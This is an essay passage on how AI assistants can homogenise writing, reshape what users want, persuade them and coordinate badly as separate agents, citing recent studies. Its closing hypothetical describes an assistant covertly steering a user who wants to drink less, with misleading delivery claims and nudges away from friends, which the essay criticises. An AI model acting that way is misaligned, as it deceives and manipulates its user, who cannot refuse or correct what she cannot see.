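Millions of people can consult the same model about different problems and still come away with similar ideas. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a language model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took neither side. Heavy users were also more likely to say that the essay was not in their own voice. Participants with access to the model chose how much to rely on it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

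Abdulhai and colleagues' second study avoids that problem because people and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. The researchers gave the drafts and feedback to three models. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made large changes in much the same direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. In one of these grammar edits, a model changed a student's claim that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons into a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

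It is less certain how similar different companies' models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they converge on similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replies that the original study's comparison was not demanding enough. When the newer study repeated the main example on 12 topics, the answers on every topic fell into more than two groups.

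Personalization could reduce the pull towards a common style. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) model a writer's style as a mixture of the style she prefers and the style of the AI system she uses. Let λ now be the weight she gives to the system's style, and ρ the extent to which her system learns from her own writing instead of everyone's. If all writers have the same λ and ρ, the equations imply that the difference between any two of them eventually becomes

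original difference × (1 − λ)/(1 − λρ)

Suppose one writer prefers short sentences 80 percent of the time and another does so 20 percent of the time, a gap of 60 points, and λ is 0.5. If their systems learn equally from everyone (ρ = 0), the gap shrinks to 30 points. If ρ is 0.5, it shrinks to 40. If each system learns only from its own user (ρ = 1), the gap stays at 60.

This is a mathematical possibility, which Thejaswi and colleagues illustrate with simulations rather than real writers. They also find that people may conform more than is good for everyone, because each person gains by sounding fluent and ignores what others lose when writing becomes less varied. The model assumes that a writer's preferred style never changes, however long she uses the system.

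### Systems that change what people want

A system designed to satisfy its user can learn what she wants or lead her to want what it already offers. She may rate it equally highly either way. Kommers and colleagues discuss a related worry, drawn from the philosopher Karen Barad, that measuring preferences also shapes them. A recommendation system creates the categories in which people can express their tastes, and may make some tastes impossible to express.

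Experiments show that chatbots can change opinions, but results differ on how much personal information helps. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated social and political questions with a human or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalization added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade and telling it to fill its replies with information mattered much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Both studies measured opinions about public issues after short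 conversations, so they can't show how an assistant might affect someone's ambitions over ten years.

Evidence about dependence is also short-term. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalized help undermined people's sense of autonomy and ownership in their writing, although it cites research in which writers generally preferred personalized tools.

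Teachers and friends also change what people want, often for the better. Edelman and colleagues therefore want systems to distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by manipulation or outside pressure. That is the right distinction, but the influence that changed what someone wants may also have led them to approve of the change, as with Tanzania's school curriculum. They could check their approval by discussing the change with people who don't use the same assistant, or by spending some time without it.

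### When each user has a separate agent

Even an assistant that understands its user perfectly has to act alongside other people's assistants. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios. In one, each user had a separate AI agent, and the agents could usually message one another. In the other, a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

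| What the users shared | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 30 | 64 |
| A queue for releasing software | 81 | 92 |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view before ordering only 47 to 67 percent of the time. In most runs, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request. With the shared computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent when groups grew from 4 to 16 users.

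These results offer only limited support for central planning, because the coordinator received every request directly and served at most a few dozen people, which is much easier than planning for a country. The researchers also assigned the values in the computing scenarios, so a higher total does not show that each user would have been happier with the result.

Shared rules often worked as well as a coordinator. In the clinic, every agent was told not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending a call. This raised success to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's score. With group orders, the most effective single change was to stop an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that differences between agents can also help. Groups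 of nine agents running a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 of 8 jobs when each agent received a different number, but only 5.12 when all nine received the same one. Agents with different numbers were less likely to crowd into the same option.

Rules for queues help less with shared activities that nobody has to book. Suppose each assistant in a town correctly predicts that its user would rather stay home tonight than go to choir practice, and advises staying home. No assistant is responsible for the choir itself. If everyone takes the advice, the choir closes, including for members who would miss it badly.

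### An assistant for someone who wants to drink less

Marta tells her AI assistant in January that she wants to drink less. In March she asks it to order dinner for six friends, with three bottles of wine.

The assistant could obey and order the wine. She would remain free to decide, and the assistant would not be claiming to know her true self. But if it ignores what she said in January, it treats a purchase as proof of what she wants. This resembles the liquor trade that prohibitionists attacked, which profited from a customer's habit whether or not he wanted to quit. The resemblance is closer if the assistant's maker earns a commission on wine.

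The assistant could instead remind Marta of what she said, ask whether she still wants the wine, and order it if she says yes. It can still repeat the German foresters' fault if it counts only bottles. Perhaps Marta wanted to stop drinking alone and thinks wine with friends is one of the good things in her life. She can tell the assistant this, which it could not have learned from a table of her weekly alcohol units. If it keeps reminding her anyway, it is acting more like the Chinese prison officials who took a denial as a sign that the treatment had to continue.

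Or the assistant could quietly steer her. It lists the wine last, says that delivery might be late, and over the following months suggests fewer evenings with the friends who drink most. Marta may drink less and feel better for it. But the assistant has committed the fault Berlin described by acting on its own view of what she really wants. It has also hidden this from her, which makes its power unaccountable, because she cannot refuse or correct something she does not know about. If she drank mainly because she was lonely, the assistant may be making her lonelier while its records show success.

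Steering would also affect people other than Marta. If a company set the same hidden default for millions of users, bars could close in towns where nobody had voted to close them, and residents would have no law to repeal.
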